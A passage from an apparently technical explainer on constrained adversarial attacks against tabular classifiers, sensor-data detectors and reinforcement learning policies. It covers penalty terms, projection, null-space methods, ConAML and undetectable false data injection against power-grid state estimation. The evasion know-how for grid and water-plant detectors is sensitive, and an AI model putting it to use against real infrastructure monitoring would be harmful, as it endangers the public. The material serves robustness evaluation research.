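| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | A 30-character host name in a 25-character web address: penalty 5 |
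| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ tiny and positive | Two equal numbers: penalty τ |
| a is one of v₁, …, vₖ | the smallest of abs(a − v₁), …, abs(a − vₖ) | A queue of 3.4 vehicles: penalty 0.4 |
| P and Q | p + q | Violations of 0.1 and 0.3: penalty 0.4 |
| P or Q | min(p, q) | Violations of 0.1 and 0.3: penalty 0.1 |

The night-time rule, written as "it is day or solar generation is zero", combines several of these penalties. Suppose that day lasts from hour 6 to hour 20. Then "it is day" means that the hour t is at least 6 and at most 20, and the whole rule has the penalty

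min( max(0, 6 − t) + max(0, t − 20), G ),

where G is the solar generation, which is never negative. At noon the first argument is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever G is. At 2 a.m. with G = 0.3, the arguments are 4 and 0.3. The penalty is 0.3, and gradient descent reduces it by lowering G.

The result changes if the controller receives the hour divided by 24. At 2 a.m. the arguments of the minimum are then 0.167 and 0.3, so the minimum depends only on the hour, and gradient descent moves the clock towards morning. If the attacker cannot change the clock, gradient descent changes nothing, even though the observation breaks the rule. But with a fixed hour the "or" is unnecessary, because the attacker can check the true hour before the attack and use G itself as the penalty whenever it is night.

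Another remedy is a soft minimum, which gives some gradient to every argument. A common form is −γ ln(e^(−p/γ) + e^(−q/γ)), which gets closer to the true minimum as γ shrinks. With γ = 0.1, the generation term in this example gets 21% of the gradient weight instead of none. However, the soft minimum is not exactly zero when the rule holds. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), which uses soft functions to train networks on rules about sequences, guarantees that the loss is zero if and only if the rule holds, but only in the limit as γ goes to zero.

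The maximum of the two penalties could also represent "and", since it is zero exactly when both rules hold. But its gradient depends only on the larger violation, so reducing the smaller one does not lower the combined penalty. With a sum, every broken rule contributes to each gradient step. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) calls the property that the maximum lacks shadow-lifting, and notes that every differentiable logic that defines "and" through min or max lacks it.

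### Constrained projected gradient descent

Simonetto and colleagues put these penalties into PGD. Their attack, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − Σᵢ pᵢ(x + δ),

where h is the classifier, y the correct label, ℓ the classification loss and pᵢ the penalty of rule i. The steps are those of PGD, limited to the features that the attacker can change. All penalties have the same weight. The sum includes only convex penalties, which have no local minima to trap gradient descent, and a repair operator handles the remaining rules after each step.

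They had first tried a simpler method, which runs plain PGD and then uses a mathematical solver to find a valid point near the result and within the budget. They tested this method, C-PGD and a genetic algorithm called MoEvA2 on their loan and botnet classifiers. MoEvA2 starts from copies of the original example and repeatedly mutates and recombines them, using the same penalties but no gradients. The loan test used 4,000 applications that the classifier should reject. The botnet data have 756 features, of which 324 are fixed, and 360 relations between features.

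| Data and attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, plain PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans, PGD then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans, C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans, MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet, plain PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet, PGD then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet, C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet, MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

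On the botnet data, the solver made every example valid, but the classifier then labelled them all correctly. Moving the examples to valid points had undone the attack, so Simonetto and colleagues treated validity as part of the search.

The penalties helped only a little on the loan applications. C-PGD achieved both validity and misclassification on 9.85% of them. It would have achieved both on about 13.6% if the two had been independent, so the two goals seem to have competed. Doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%. On the botnet data, the penalties interfered with misclassification and produced no valid examples.

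Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) later kept the loss and improved the optimiser in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. They suspected four faults in C-PGD: it shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, does not adjust to whether the loss is improving, does not check validity between steps, and always starts from the original example. Their CAPGD halves the step when progress stalls, carries momentum from earlier steps, repairs each intermediate result and adds a second run from a random point.

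They attacked five network architectures on each of four datasets. C-PGD succeeded on 132 examples, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those plus 6,597 others on which every earlier gradient attack had failed. One loan classifier's accuracy stayed at 68.3% under C-PGD but fell to 0.2% under CAPGD, and to 5.3% under CAPGD without its repair step. Most of CAPGD's improvement over C-PGD there therefore came from better optimisation of the same penalties. However, both attacks took only 10 steps in this comparison, which may have hurt C-PGD more.

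Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) reused the construction in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* to attack TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two classifiers that are pretrained on synthetic tables and label new rows by comparing them with examples in their input. The attack ran CAPGD first, then the genetic algorithm on the remaining rows. On the loan data, it cut accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, while the most robust specialised network kept 52.6%.

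### A Carlini–Wagner objective with penalties

For a policy, the corresponding minimum-norm attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(o + δ) + Σⱼ λⱼ pⱼ(o + δ),

where f is the margin function with its floor at −κ, pⱼ is the penalty of rule j and λⱼ is its weight. This objective is a derivation from the Carlini–Wagner attack and C-PGD, and it has no experimental results on policies behind it.

Published attacks on reinforcement learning agents use parts of this approach. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) applies the Carlini–Wagner formulation to Q-values and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the agent take a chosen action. *PGN* (2023) trains a network to generate perturbations against DQN agents and penalises those whose ℓ2 norm exceeds a threshold, which enforces the perturbation budget rather than a validity constraint.

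*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* comes closer to a validity penalty. Its adversary samples perturbations from a distribution, and the objective penalises that distribution's divergence from a prior over the perturbations expected in the environment. The adversary may use only perturbations to which the prior gives positive probability, so a prior that gave invalid observations zero probability would rule them out completely, but someone would have to construct it.

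#### The battery example

Without a penalty, the smallest perturbation δ that brings the battery controller's margin to zero violates the balance N = L − G by 0.067. We can isolate the effect of the penalty by holding the margin at zero and minimising the squared norm of δ plus a penalty on the balance error e = L − G − N.

| Penalty | Weight | Balance error | ‖δ‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.067 | 0.082 |
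| Squared, λe² | 1 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Squared, λe² | 10 | 0.0027 | 0.092 |
| Absolute value, λ·abs(e) | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Absolute value, λ·abs(e) | above about 0.057 | 0 | 0.093 |

With the squared penalty, the error is 0.067/(1 + 7λ/3), which never reaches zero. The penalty's slope, 2λe, shrinks with the error e, so the minimum always keeps a small error in exchange for a shorter perturbation. The absolute-value penalty has the same slope until the error reaches zero. Once its weight exceeds 0.057, the minimum satisfies the rule exactly, at L = 0.614, G = 0.443 and N = 0.171. Satisfying the rule makes the smallest successful perturbation 13% longer.

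That constant slope also makes the optimiser oscillate around the point where the rule is satisfied. A step of fixed length overshoots the point, the gradient changes sign, and the next step overshoots it from the other side. The optimiser has to shrink its steps to settle there.

#### How the weights interact with c

In a real attack the margin isn't fixed, and the search over c changes how strongly the objective favours lowering it. In the battery example, while the margin is positive, an absolute-value penalty makes the observation satisfy the rule only if λ is at least two thirds of c. With a squared penalty, the violation is c/(1 + 3λ), so doubling c doubles it for a given λ.

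The Carlini–Wagner search raises c whenever a run fails, which is wrong if the run failed because the observation was invalid. An attacker who adds penalties should raise c only if the action stayed the same. If the action changed but the observation breaks a rule, the attacker should raise that rule's weight instead, because raising c would make the violation worse. A simpler option is to tie the weights to c. In the battery example, setting λ = c preserves the balance at every stage of the search. The value of c needed to change the action then rises from 0.067 to 0.086, because the balance blocks the most efficient direction.

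#### Why the features need a common scale

The same observations satisfy the balance whether the attacker writes it in watts or kilowatts, but in watts the absolute-value penalty is a thousand times as large and the squared penalty a million times as large. The choice of units also affects the norm, which adds squared changes in hours to squared changes in power. Simonetto and colleagues scale every feature to the range from 0 to 1, which makes equal weights at least a reasonable starting point.

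Scaling the features changes a rule's formula, though. If load and net demand range from 0 to 10 kilowatts and generation from 0 to 5, the balance for the scaled features l, g and n is 10n = 10l − 5g. The safest approach is to convert the features back to their original units, evaluate the rule there, and divide the violation by a typical size.

The penalty weight an attack needs also depends on the scale of the action scores. C-PGD's equal weights would be large enough for the battery controller, where a penalty weight of two thirds relative to the margin suffices. If all the controller's scores were 100 times as large, it would behave identically, but the same attack would need a weight of 67.

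### What an augmented Lagrangian adds

If each of three rules has its own weight, and c and each weight have 20 candidate values, a full grid search takes 160,000 runs for one observation. Very large weights avoid this search but make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the objective curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. With a squared penalty of weight 1,000, the battery objective curves about 3,000 times as sharply across the rule as along it. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it moves along the rule very slowly.

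An augmented Lagrangian sets the weights during the search. For one equation with error e, it adds μe + λe² to the objective, where μ is the multiplier. The attacker keeps λ moderate, minimizes the objective, replaces μ with μ + 2λe, and repeats. While an error remains, each update changes μ so that the next minimum comes closer to satisfying the equation.

In the battery example with λ = 1 and μ starting at 0, the balance error is 0.020 in the first round, 0.006 in the second and 0.0018 in the third, so each round removes 70% of the remaining error. The multiplier rises from 0.040 to 0.052 to 0.056 and approaches 0.057, which is the weight at which the absolute-value penalty becomes exact. The attacker doesn't need to know this weight in advance. With the squared penalty alone, a weight of 1 leaves an error of 0.020, but with the multiplier added, the same weight lets the attacker bring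 the error as close to zero as they like by running more rounds. An inequality constraint works in much the same way, except that its multiplier never falls below zero.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to image classifiers. It treats the change of label as the constraint, so the multiplier replaces c. This avoids the Carlini–Wagner search for c, whose best value can vary by orders of magnitude between images and models. The textbook version was too slow because it solves the whole problem before every update of μ, so the attack updates μ after every gradient step and averages it over recent steps to prevent sudden jumps. In one example, the averaging reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

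On CIFAR-10 colour images, the attack found slightly smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner, with a median norm of 0.38 against 0.40, and needed 1,000 gradient computations per image instead of about 8,000. It also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the result. For a DQN, whose scores depend on the size of the rewards, this would remove one reason to retune the weights, as long as the agent has at least three actions.

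Rony and colleagues constrained only pixel ranges, which they enforced by clipping, and had no rules relating features to each other. Giving each validity constraint its own multiplier follows directly from their method, but their results don't show how well this would work with hundreds of rules.

### Where penalties fail

#### Flat and conflicting gradients

In the night-time rule, the minimum can have a zero gradient with respect to the only feature the attacker can change. A product can cause a similar problem. If power must equal voltage times current and the current is zero, changing the voltage does not affect the violation, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the voltage is zero.

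Penalties can also cancel each other. If fixing one broken rule requires more solar generation and fixing another requires less, two absolute-value penalties of equal weight leave generation unchanged. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure on the botnet data to such conflicts, since the loss contained hundreds of terms with differing or opposed gradients. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. CAPGD also failed on this dataset for all five architectures, and more gradient steps did not help.

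#### Non-convex rules

The penalty for the whole-number rule on vehicle counts is the distance to the nearest whole number, so it is zero at 3 and at 4 vehicles and 0.5 halfway between them. Suppose the queue starts at 3. If the penalty's weight exceeds the size of the margin term's gradient, the queue stays at 3. If the weight is smaller, the margin term pushes the queue past 4 and 5 until the norm term stops it, usually at a fraction. No single weight reliably moves the queue to another whole number. C-PGD avoids this problem by leaving such rules to its repair operator.

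#### Tolerances

Computers round numbers, so a checker has to accept small errors in an equation. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would accept the battery observation, whose balance error is 0.0027 (27 watts on a 10-kilowatt scale). With a tolerance of 0.001, it would reject it.

A violation that small can account for the whole attack. For example, a second controller could have a margin equal to the original one minus 20e. Real observations always have e = 0, so the two controllers behave identically in normal use, and training would never reveal the extra term. An attacker who raises L by 0.0033 and lowers G and N by 0.0033 each creates an error of 0.01, which pushes the second controller's margin below zero. The perturbation has a norm of only 0.006, about a sixteenth of what a strictly valid attack on the first controller needs. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this attack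 as valid and report a serious weakness that may not exist when observations are strictly valid. Repeating the attack with a much smaller tolerance would expose the mistake.

#### An optimiser that fails

Researchers usually evaluate constrained attacks by robust accuracy, the share of examples that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy count an example as correctly classified if the attack on it returns an invalid input. This is sensible when the classifier's users would reject invalid inputs, but a poor optimiser then makes the classifier look robust.

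Their botnet results show how large this effect can be. The table gives the five architectures' accuracy before an attack, after CAPGD, and after 100 iterations of the genetic algorithm.

| Architecture | No attack | CAPGD | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
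| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The gradient attack never fooled any of the five models. The genetic algorithm fooled TabNet every time, and with 1,000 iterations it did the same to RLN and VIME. In the 2021 experiment, its success rate on the botnet data rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500. TabTransformer and STG withstood both attacks, which could mean that they are robust or that a better search would succeed.

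The same doubt applies to malware. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) calls all its malware classifiers completely robust, but also describes the malware dataset, with its 24,222 features, as hard to attack. The genetic algorithm had fooled an earlier malware classifier, a random forest, on 39.3% of the examples.

Optimisers can fail even when no rules link the features. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a digit classifier trained to resist perturbations, and it succeeded on only 3% of the images. Giving it ten times as many steps barely changed its average success rate across their four digit classifiers. Their own attack succeeded on every image, so the 3% reflected a weakness of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

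With a policy, the same mistake would show up as an unchanged reward. An evaluator can check for it by recording why the attack failed at each step where it did. If the perturbation left the action unchanged even without the penalties, the policy may be robust at that observation. If the perturbation changed the action but still violated a constraint, the attack needs better penalty weights, more restarts or a gradient-free search before the evaluator credits the policy with robustness.

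## Projection and change of variables for physical constraints

A penalty lets the search pass through invalid observations and then pushes it back towards valid ones. When the features are continuous and the rules are ranges or linear equations, the attacker can instead confine the search to observations that obey the rules. The attacker then has no penalty weight to tune, and only rounding error can violate the rules. Most experiments with these methods attacked classifiers, including detectors of false sensor data, rather than reinforcement learning agents, but the algebra depends only on the rules, so it also applies to a policy that receives the same features.

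### Clipping and masks

PGD uses clipping to stay within an ℓ∞ budget, but clipping works for any set of feature ranges. Because each range limits a single feature, moving every out-of-range feature to its nearest limit gives the nearest point in the box defined by the ranges. A one-way access constraint is also a range. In Saleh and colleagues' traffic example, where the attacker could only add vehicles, a queue of 3 could take values from 3 to 23.

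When the attacker cannot change some features, it multiplies each step by a mask, a vector with a 1 for every feature it can change and a 0 for every other feature.

Both methods treat features one at a time, so neither can preserve a balance such as N = L − G.

### Three ways to keep a linear balance

Linear balances have the form Ao = b, with one row of the matrix A for each balance. The true observation o satisfies them, so o + δ satisfies them if and only if Aδ = 0. In the battery example, A is the single row (1, −1, −1) and b is zero. If sensor noise causes a small imbalance Ao − b in the unperturbed readings, a perturbation with Aδ = 0 does not change it.

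**Projection.** Suppose a gradient step has produced a perturbation v that breaks the balances. The nearest valid perturbation minimises ½‖δ − v‖² subject to Aδ = 0. With a vector μ of multipliers for the balances, setting the derivative to zero gives δ = v − Aᵀμ. Substituting this into Aδ = 0 gives μ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹Av, and therefore

δ = Pv, with P = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

The inverse exists as long as no balance equation follows from the others, so the attacker first removes redundant rows. For the battery, P subtracts a third of the balance error δ_L − δ_G − δ_N from δ_L and adds the same amount to both δ_G and δ_N.

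Zhang and Sikdar (2022), in *Ensemble and Transfer Adversarial Attack on Smart Grid Demand-Response Mechanisms*, used this projector to keep the day's total constant in electricity demand forecasts. They attacked neural networks that detect false forecasts, each covering the 48 half-hours of a day. When the constraint matrix is a single row of 48 ones, P subtracts the average change from every entry, so the changes add up to zero. Two versions of their attack changed the day's total by about 12 kW on average, while standard attacks changed it by 35 to 353 kW. Against three detectors whose gradients the attack had not used, the two versions succeeded 72% and 73% of the time, about as often as the best standard attack.

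An exact projection would have left the total unchanged, so something else in the procedure must have changed it. Clipping after the projection would do this, but Zhang and Sikdar do not explain the discrepancy. Their attack also combined gradients from five networks, so the comparison does not isolate the projection's effect.

**Null-space parametrisation.** The perturbations with Aδ = 0 form the null space of A. The attacker computes a matrix Z whose columns span this space and writes δ = Zu. Every choice of u then gives a valid perturbation. With d features and k independent balances, u has d − k entries. The battery has three features and one balance, so two columns are enough:

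- (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises load and generation together and leaves net demand alone.
- (1, −1, 2)/√6 raises load, lowers generation by the same amount, and raises net demand by twice that amount.

These columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so δ and u have the same ℓ2 norm. In that case P = ZZᵀ.

**Elimination.** The attacker can also solve the balance equations for some features and compute those features from the rest. For the battery, the optimiser varies only L and G, and the attack sets N = L − G before passing the observation to the policy. Automatic differentiation then accounts for how L and G affect the margin through N. This is the easiest method to program, but the attacker must still include N in the norm.

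### Where each method enters the Carlini–Wagner loop

With the projector, the attacker optimises δ directly and multiplies it by P after every step. Projecting only the gradient isn't enough, because Adam rescales each feature separately. Its first step moves every feature by about η. For the battery, this step is (η, −η, η), which violates the balance by η even though the projected gradient satisfies it. PGD's sign steps have the same problem.

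With the null-space method, Adam updates u instead of w. It can rescale the entries of u freely because any u is valid. With elimination, the optimiser varies the independent features, and the attack recomputes the dependent ones each time before it evaluates the margin.

The tanh change of variables keeps each feature in range, but it does not work with the projector or the null-space method, because a balance that is linear in the features is not linear in w. It does work with elimination, where it bounds the independent features but not the dependent ones. In the battery example, tanh keeps L and G between 0 and 1, but N becomes negative whenever G exceeds L.

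A nested change of variables solves this problem for the battery. Let s(w) = ½(tanh(w) + 1), as before, and set

L = s(w₁), G = L · s(w₂), N = L − G.

Generation is now a fraction of load, so all three features stay in range and the balance holds for every w₁ and w₂. This method requires a simple feasible set. When dozens of balances and ranges overlap, there is usually no formula for the change of variables.

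### The battery example within the balance

The table compares the smallest perturbation that ignores the balance with three that keep it.

| Method | δ_L | δ_G | δ_N | ‖δ‖₂ | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the balance | 0.033 | −0.067 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Project that perturbation afterwards | 0.011 | −0.044 | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Optimise inside the balance | 0.014 | −0.057 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0 |
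| Eliminate N, smallest step in L and G | 0.031 | −0.046 | 0.077 | 0.095 | 0 |

Projecting the finished perturbation restores the balance, but the margin rises to 0.044 and the controller keeps charging. The projection removes the part of the perturbation that violated the balance, and that part had also lowered the margin. The same thing happened when Simonetto and colleagues applied a solver to their botnet examples.

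Optimising under the balance constraint gives the same perturbation as a sufficiently heavy absolute-value penalty, and a slightly longer step changes the action. The attack finds this perturbation by projecting the margin's gradient (−1, 2, −1) onto the constraint, which gives (−1, 4, −5)/3, and moving in the opposite direction until the margin reaches zero. For this linear controller, the projected perturbation points in the right direction but needs to be 29% longer. A neural network's gradient changes as the observation changes, so the attack has to project at every step.

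Elimination gives a slightly different answer if the attacker minimises only the changes to L and G. The norm then leaves out changes to N, so the search changes N more. Measured over all three features, the resulting perturbation is 2% longer than necessary. Computing the norm from L, G and N together removes the difference.

#### Fixed features

Applying a mask and then the projector can undo the mask. If the attacker cannot change the load, the mask turns the first perturbation in the table into (0, −0.067, 0.033), which breaks the balance by 0.033. The projector then restores the balance partly by lowering the load by 0.011. Deleting the load's column from A and projecting only the other two features keeps the load fixed. The smallest successful perturbation is then (0, −0.067, 0.067), with norm 0.094. An attacker who can change only one of the three readings has no valid perturbation.

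### Adding ranges and a budget

When balances and ranges apply together, the nearest valid observation z to a point v solves

minimise ½‖z − v‖² subject to Az = b and l ≤ z ≤ u,

where l and u now hold the lower and upper limits. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it reliably. It can be slow inside an attack, though. A Carlini–Wagner search with 200,000 gradient steps would have to solve 200,000 of these programmes for one observation.

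With a single balance a·z = b, there is a shortcut. The solution has the form

zᵢ = clip(vᵢ − λaᵢ, lᵢ, uᵢ),

with the same multiplier λ for every feature. As λ rises, a·z never increases, so the attacker can find the right value by bisection. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also uses one multiplier to project onto an ℓ1 budget and a set of ranges at once.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) solves a similar problem for classifiers, where the plane is a linear approximation of the decision boundary. If that plane does not intersect the box of allowed values, the attack returns the corner closest to the plane. A balance constraint always intersects the box if the true observation is valid, because that observation satisfies both the balance and the limits. If a solver finds no solution, this therefore indicates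 a mistake in A, b or the limits, or noise in the true readings.

#### Why two projections in turn can fail

Alternately projecting onto the balance constraint and clipping to the bounds approaches a valid observation, but not always the nearest one.

Suppose a long gradient step takes the battery perturbation to (0.03, −0.12, 0.15), which keeps the balance, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.07. Clipping gives (0.03, −0.07, 0.07), which breaks the balance by 0.03. Repeated projection and clipping converge to (0.015, −0.055, 0.070). This perturbation is valid, but the margin is still 0.005 and the controller keeps charging. The quadratic programme gives (0, −0.07, 0.07), which is nearer to the starting point and lowers the margin to −0.01. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant of alternating projection that stores the correction from each set, also converges to the nearest point.

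More gradient steps might have repaired the weaker result, so the damage in a real attack has to be measured. Croce and Hein (2021) did this in *Mind the Box* for image classifiers with an ℓ1 budget. Earlier attacks had projected onto the budget and then clipped the pixels to [0, 1]. For example, suppose two pixels are at 0.9 and 0.5, the step is (0.5, 0.4) and the budget is 0.5. Projecting onto the budget gives (0.3, 0.2), and clipping reduces this to (0.1, 0.2), leaving 0.2 of the budget unused. The exact projection onto both constraints is (0.1, 0.4), which uses the whole budget.

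Croce and Hein proved that the approximate projection never lands further from the original image in the ℓ1 norm than the exact projection does, and that it keeps the attack from reaching part of the feasible set. On two classifiers of small colour images, the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tried and took essentially no longer to compute. The error in the approximate projection had therefore made some earlier estimates of robustness too high.

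*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) notes that projecting onto the box and then onto an ℓ2 ball at least gives a feasible point, because the second projection only shrinks the perturbation towards the true observation, which is in the box. Shrinking also preserves Aδ = 0. When the constraints are balances and an ℓ2 budget, with no ranges, applying P and then shrinking gives the exact nearest point.

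### ConAML and physical sensors

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, applied elimination to sensors in physical systems. Their victims were neural networks that classify readings as normal or false, not reinforcement learning agents. For linear equations, each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and set it to zero for sensors the attacker cannot change.
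2. Divide the remaining sensors into independent and dependent ones, so that the equations give Δ_D = BΔ_I for some matrix B.
3. Keep the gradient G_I of the independent sensors and replace the dependent part with BG_I.
4. Scale the result so that its largest entry has a chosen size, and add it to the perturbation.

The attack stops when the network misclassifies the readings or the steps run out. Every step satisfies the equations, and so does their sum.

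The third step, as printed, is flawed because it discards G_D. A change to an independent sensor also affects the loss through the dependent sensors, so its full gradient is G_I + BᵀG_D. Suppose two readings have a fixed sum, and raising the first increases the loss by 1 per unit while raising the second increases it by 3. The algorithm raises the first and lowers the second, which reduces the loss by 2 per unit. The full gradient would give the opposite step.

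Projection requires a convex feasible set, not a convex loss, and linear constraints always define a convex set. Li and colleagues decided against PGD because neural networks are not convex, but that does not rule out projection.

For inequality constraints, the attack first takes an ordinary gradient step. If the result violates any inequalities, the attack returns to the last valid point, treats those inequalities as equations, and takes a step parallel to their boundaries. If this step violates further inequalities, the attack treats those as equations too and tries again. After a valid step, it goes back to treating them all as inequalities.

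Li and colleagues also studied an attacker who cannot see the other sensors. This attacker draws many plausible sets of values for the missing readings and looks for one perturbation that works for most of them.

They tested the attack on two systems:

- The IEEE 39-bus system is a standard simulated power grid. The detector received the flow on 46 lines, and the attacker could change 10, 13 or 15 of them, subject to linear equations.
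- SWaT is a small working water treatment plant with public data. The detector received 25 sensor readings, and the attacker could change 2, 5 or 7 flow meters, subject to inequalities. For example, one flow could not exceed the flow upstream of it.

Without any attack on the detectors, their accuracy was 98.3% and 97.2%. The table gives the share of false readings they still caught, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

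| Attacker | Grid: 10 | 13 | 15 | Water: 2 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's gradients, no constraints | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector's gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Surrogate, sees all sensors | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% | 0% | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Surrogate, sees only its own sensors | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 88.4% |

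When the attack used the detector's own gradients, the constraints barely reduced its success. In the grid experiment with 10 sensors, however, they reduced the norm of the false data from about 4,077 to 2,528. This reduction matters because the attack aimed to hide a large falsification.

In five of the six cases, attackers with a surrogate did better when they saw fewer sensors, probably because the attack stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. An attacker who sees everything may stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, while one who must succeed for many possible readings has to go further.

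The autoencoder in the last row, an earlier method, passes the altered readings through a network trained to reproduce normal ones, so that the output might satisfy rules nobody has written down. On the grid, every example evaded the detector, but more than 90% broke the physical equations, so a conventional check would have removed them.

Li and colleagues set loose constraints for the water plant, allowing two flows that should be equal to differ by twice the largest difference in the data. An attack can therefore use combinations of readings that never occurred in normal operation, which may explain some of its success.

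### The residual test in power grids

The equations in the grid experiment come from Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. A control centre has m meter readings z and uses them to estimate n state variables x, such as voltage angles, with n smaller than m. In the linear approximation that engineers call the DC model,

z = Hx + e,

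where H depends on the grid's layout and lines, and e is measurement error. The control centre computes the least-squares estimate x̂ and then the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how badly the readings disagree with one another. A residual above a threshold signals bad data.

Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

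‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual has not changed, so the test cannot detect the attack however large c is.

This is a null-space parametrisation with H in place of Z and c in place of u. Liu, Ning and Reiter also write the condition as Ba = 0, with B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I. The first term of B projects onto the column space of H, and it equals the projector P if the columns of H span the null space of A. For the battery, the state is (L, G), and the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The perturbations that keep the balance are therefore those of the form Hc = (c₁, c₂, c₁ − c₂).

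Liu, Ning and Reiter used the same algebra to prove that such a perturbation always exists if the attacker can change at least m − n + 1 readings. The battery has three readings and two state variables, so any two readings are enough. Fewer can be enough in a large grid, where each state variable affects only nearby meters. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to change 10 readings to alter one chosen state variable.

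The victim in this result is a formula with a threshold, not a neural network or a policy, but the result also describes the feasible set for a policy that receives readings after such a test. An evaluator could run the Carlini–Wagner attack on that policy with c as the variable.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the correct H. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (Du, Pierrou and Wang, 2021) derives the effect of using H + ΔH instead. The perturbation then contains an extra term ΔHc, and the part of ΔHc that no change of state can explain enters the residual. This part doubles when c doubles, so a larger attack may be detected even if a small one is not. The same applies to any A. An attacker who believes that N = L − 0.95G would break the battery's true balance by about 0.003 when lowering generation by 0.057.

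### Nonlinear laws

Many physical laws are nonlinear, and these rarely have an exact projection formula. In a direct-current circuit, for example, power P equals voltage V times current I, so the values V = 1, I = 0.5 and P = 0.5 satisfy the law.

#### Linearisation

The attacker can replace the law with its tangent at the current point and use the linear methods. For the circuit, the tangent gives δ_P = V·δ_I + I·δ_V. If the attacker raises voltage and current by 0.1 each from V = 1 and I = 0.5, this formula gives δ_P = 0.15. The correct change is 1.1 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.16, so the error is 0.01. The error equals δ_V·δ_I, so halving both changes divides it by four. If the attacker makes the full change in two equal steps and computes a new tangent for the second, the total error is 0.005.

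The DC model of a power grid is a linearisation of this kind. The full AC equations also include reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System* (2015) points out that an estimator based on the AC equations will detect a perturbation Hc if c is too large.

#### Recomputing the dependent features

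If the law gives some features as an explicit function of the others, elimination still works exactly. The attacker changes V and I and then sets P = VI. Li and colleagues describe this method in an appendix but did not test it. For the AC equations, readings follow from the state through a known nonlinear function h. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) uses the perturbation

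a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂),

which leaves the residual unchanged just as Hc does in the linear case. An attack on a policy can vary c and follow the gradient back through h. The only errors are rounding and any mistake in h or x̂.

#### Iterative solvers

Sometimes the law defines a feature only implicitly. Suppose a source at voltage 1 supplies a load through a line with resistance 0.1. The load draws power P, so the current is P/V and the voltage at the load satisfies

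V² − V + 0.1P = 0.

This equation has a formula for V, but the equations for a whole grid do not. Power-flow programs solve them by repeatedly correcting a guess, often with Newton's method, which solves a linear approximation of the equations at the current guess and uses the solution as the next guess. For P = 0.5 and a first guess of V = 1, the left-hand side, which should be zero, is 0.05. It falls to 0.0025 after one Newton step and 0.000008 after two. The attacker chooses when to stop, so the remaining error can be very small.

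Newton's method can still fail to converge or converge to the wrong solution. The equation has a second solution at V = 0.053, which the method finds from any first guess below 0.5. If P exceeds 2.5, no voltage satisfies the equation, and the attack must reject the perturbation.

A simulator can enforce the physical constraints if the adversary changes the system itself. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked reinforcement learning agents that operate simulated grids, and cut the performance of competition-winning agents by more than 90%. Their adversary disconnected power lines and the simulator recomputed the flows, so the observations obeyed the power-flow equations without any projection. Unlike an attack on observations, however, this attack changed the true state of the grid.

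#### Differentiating through a solver

A gradient attack on observations must also account for how the solved features change with the ones the attacker varies. Treating V as a constant, as ConAML mistakenly does, ignores the dependent feature's effect on the loss.

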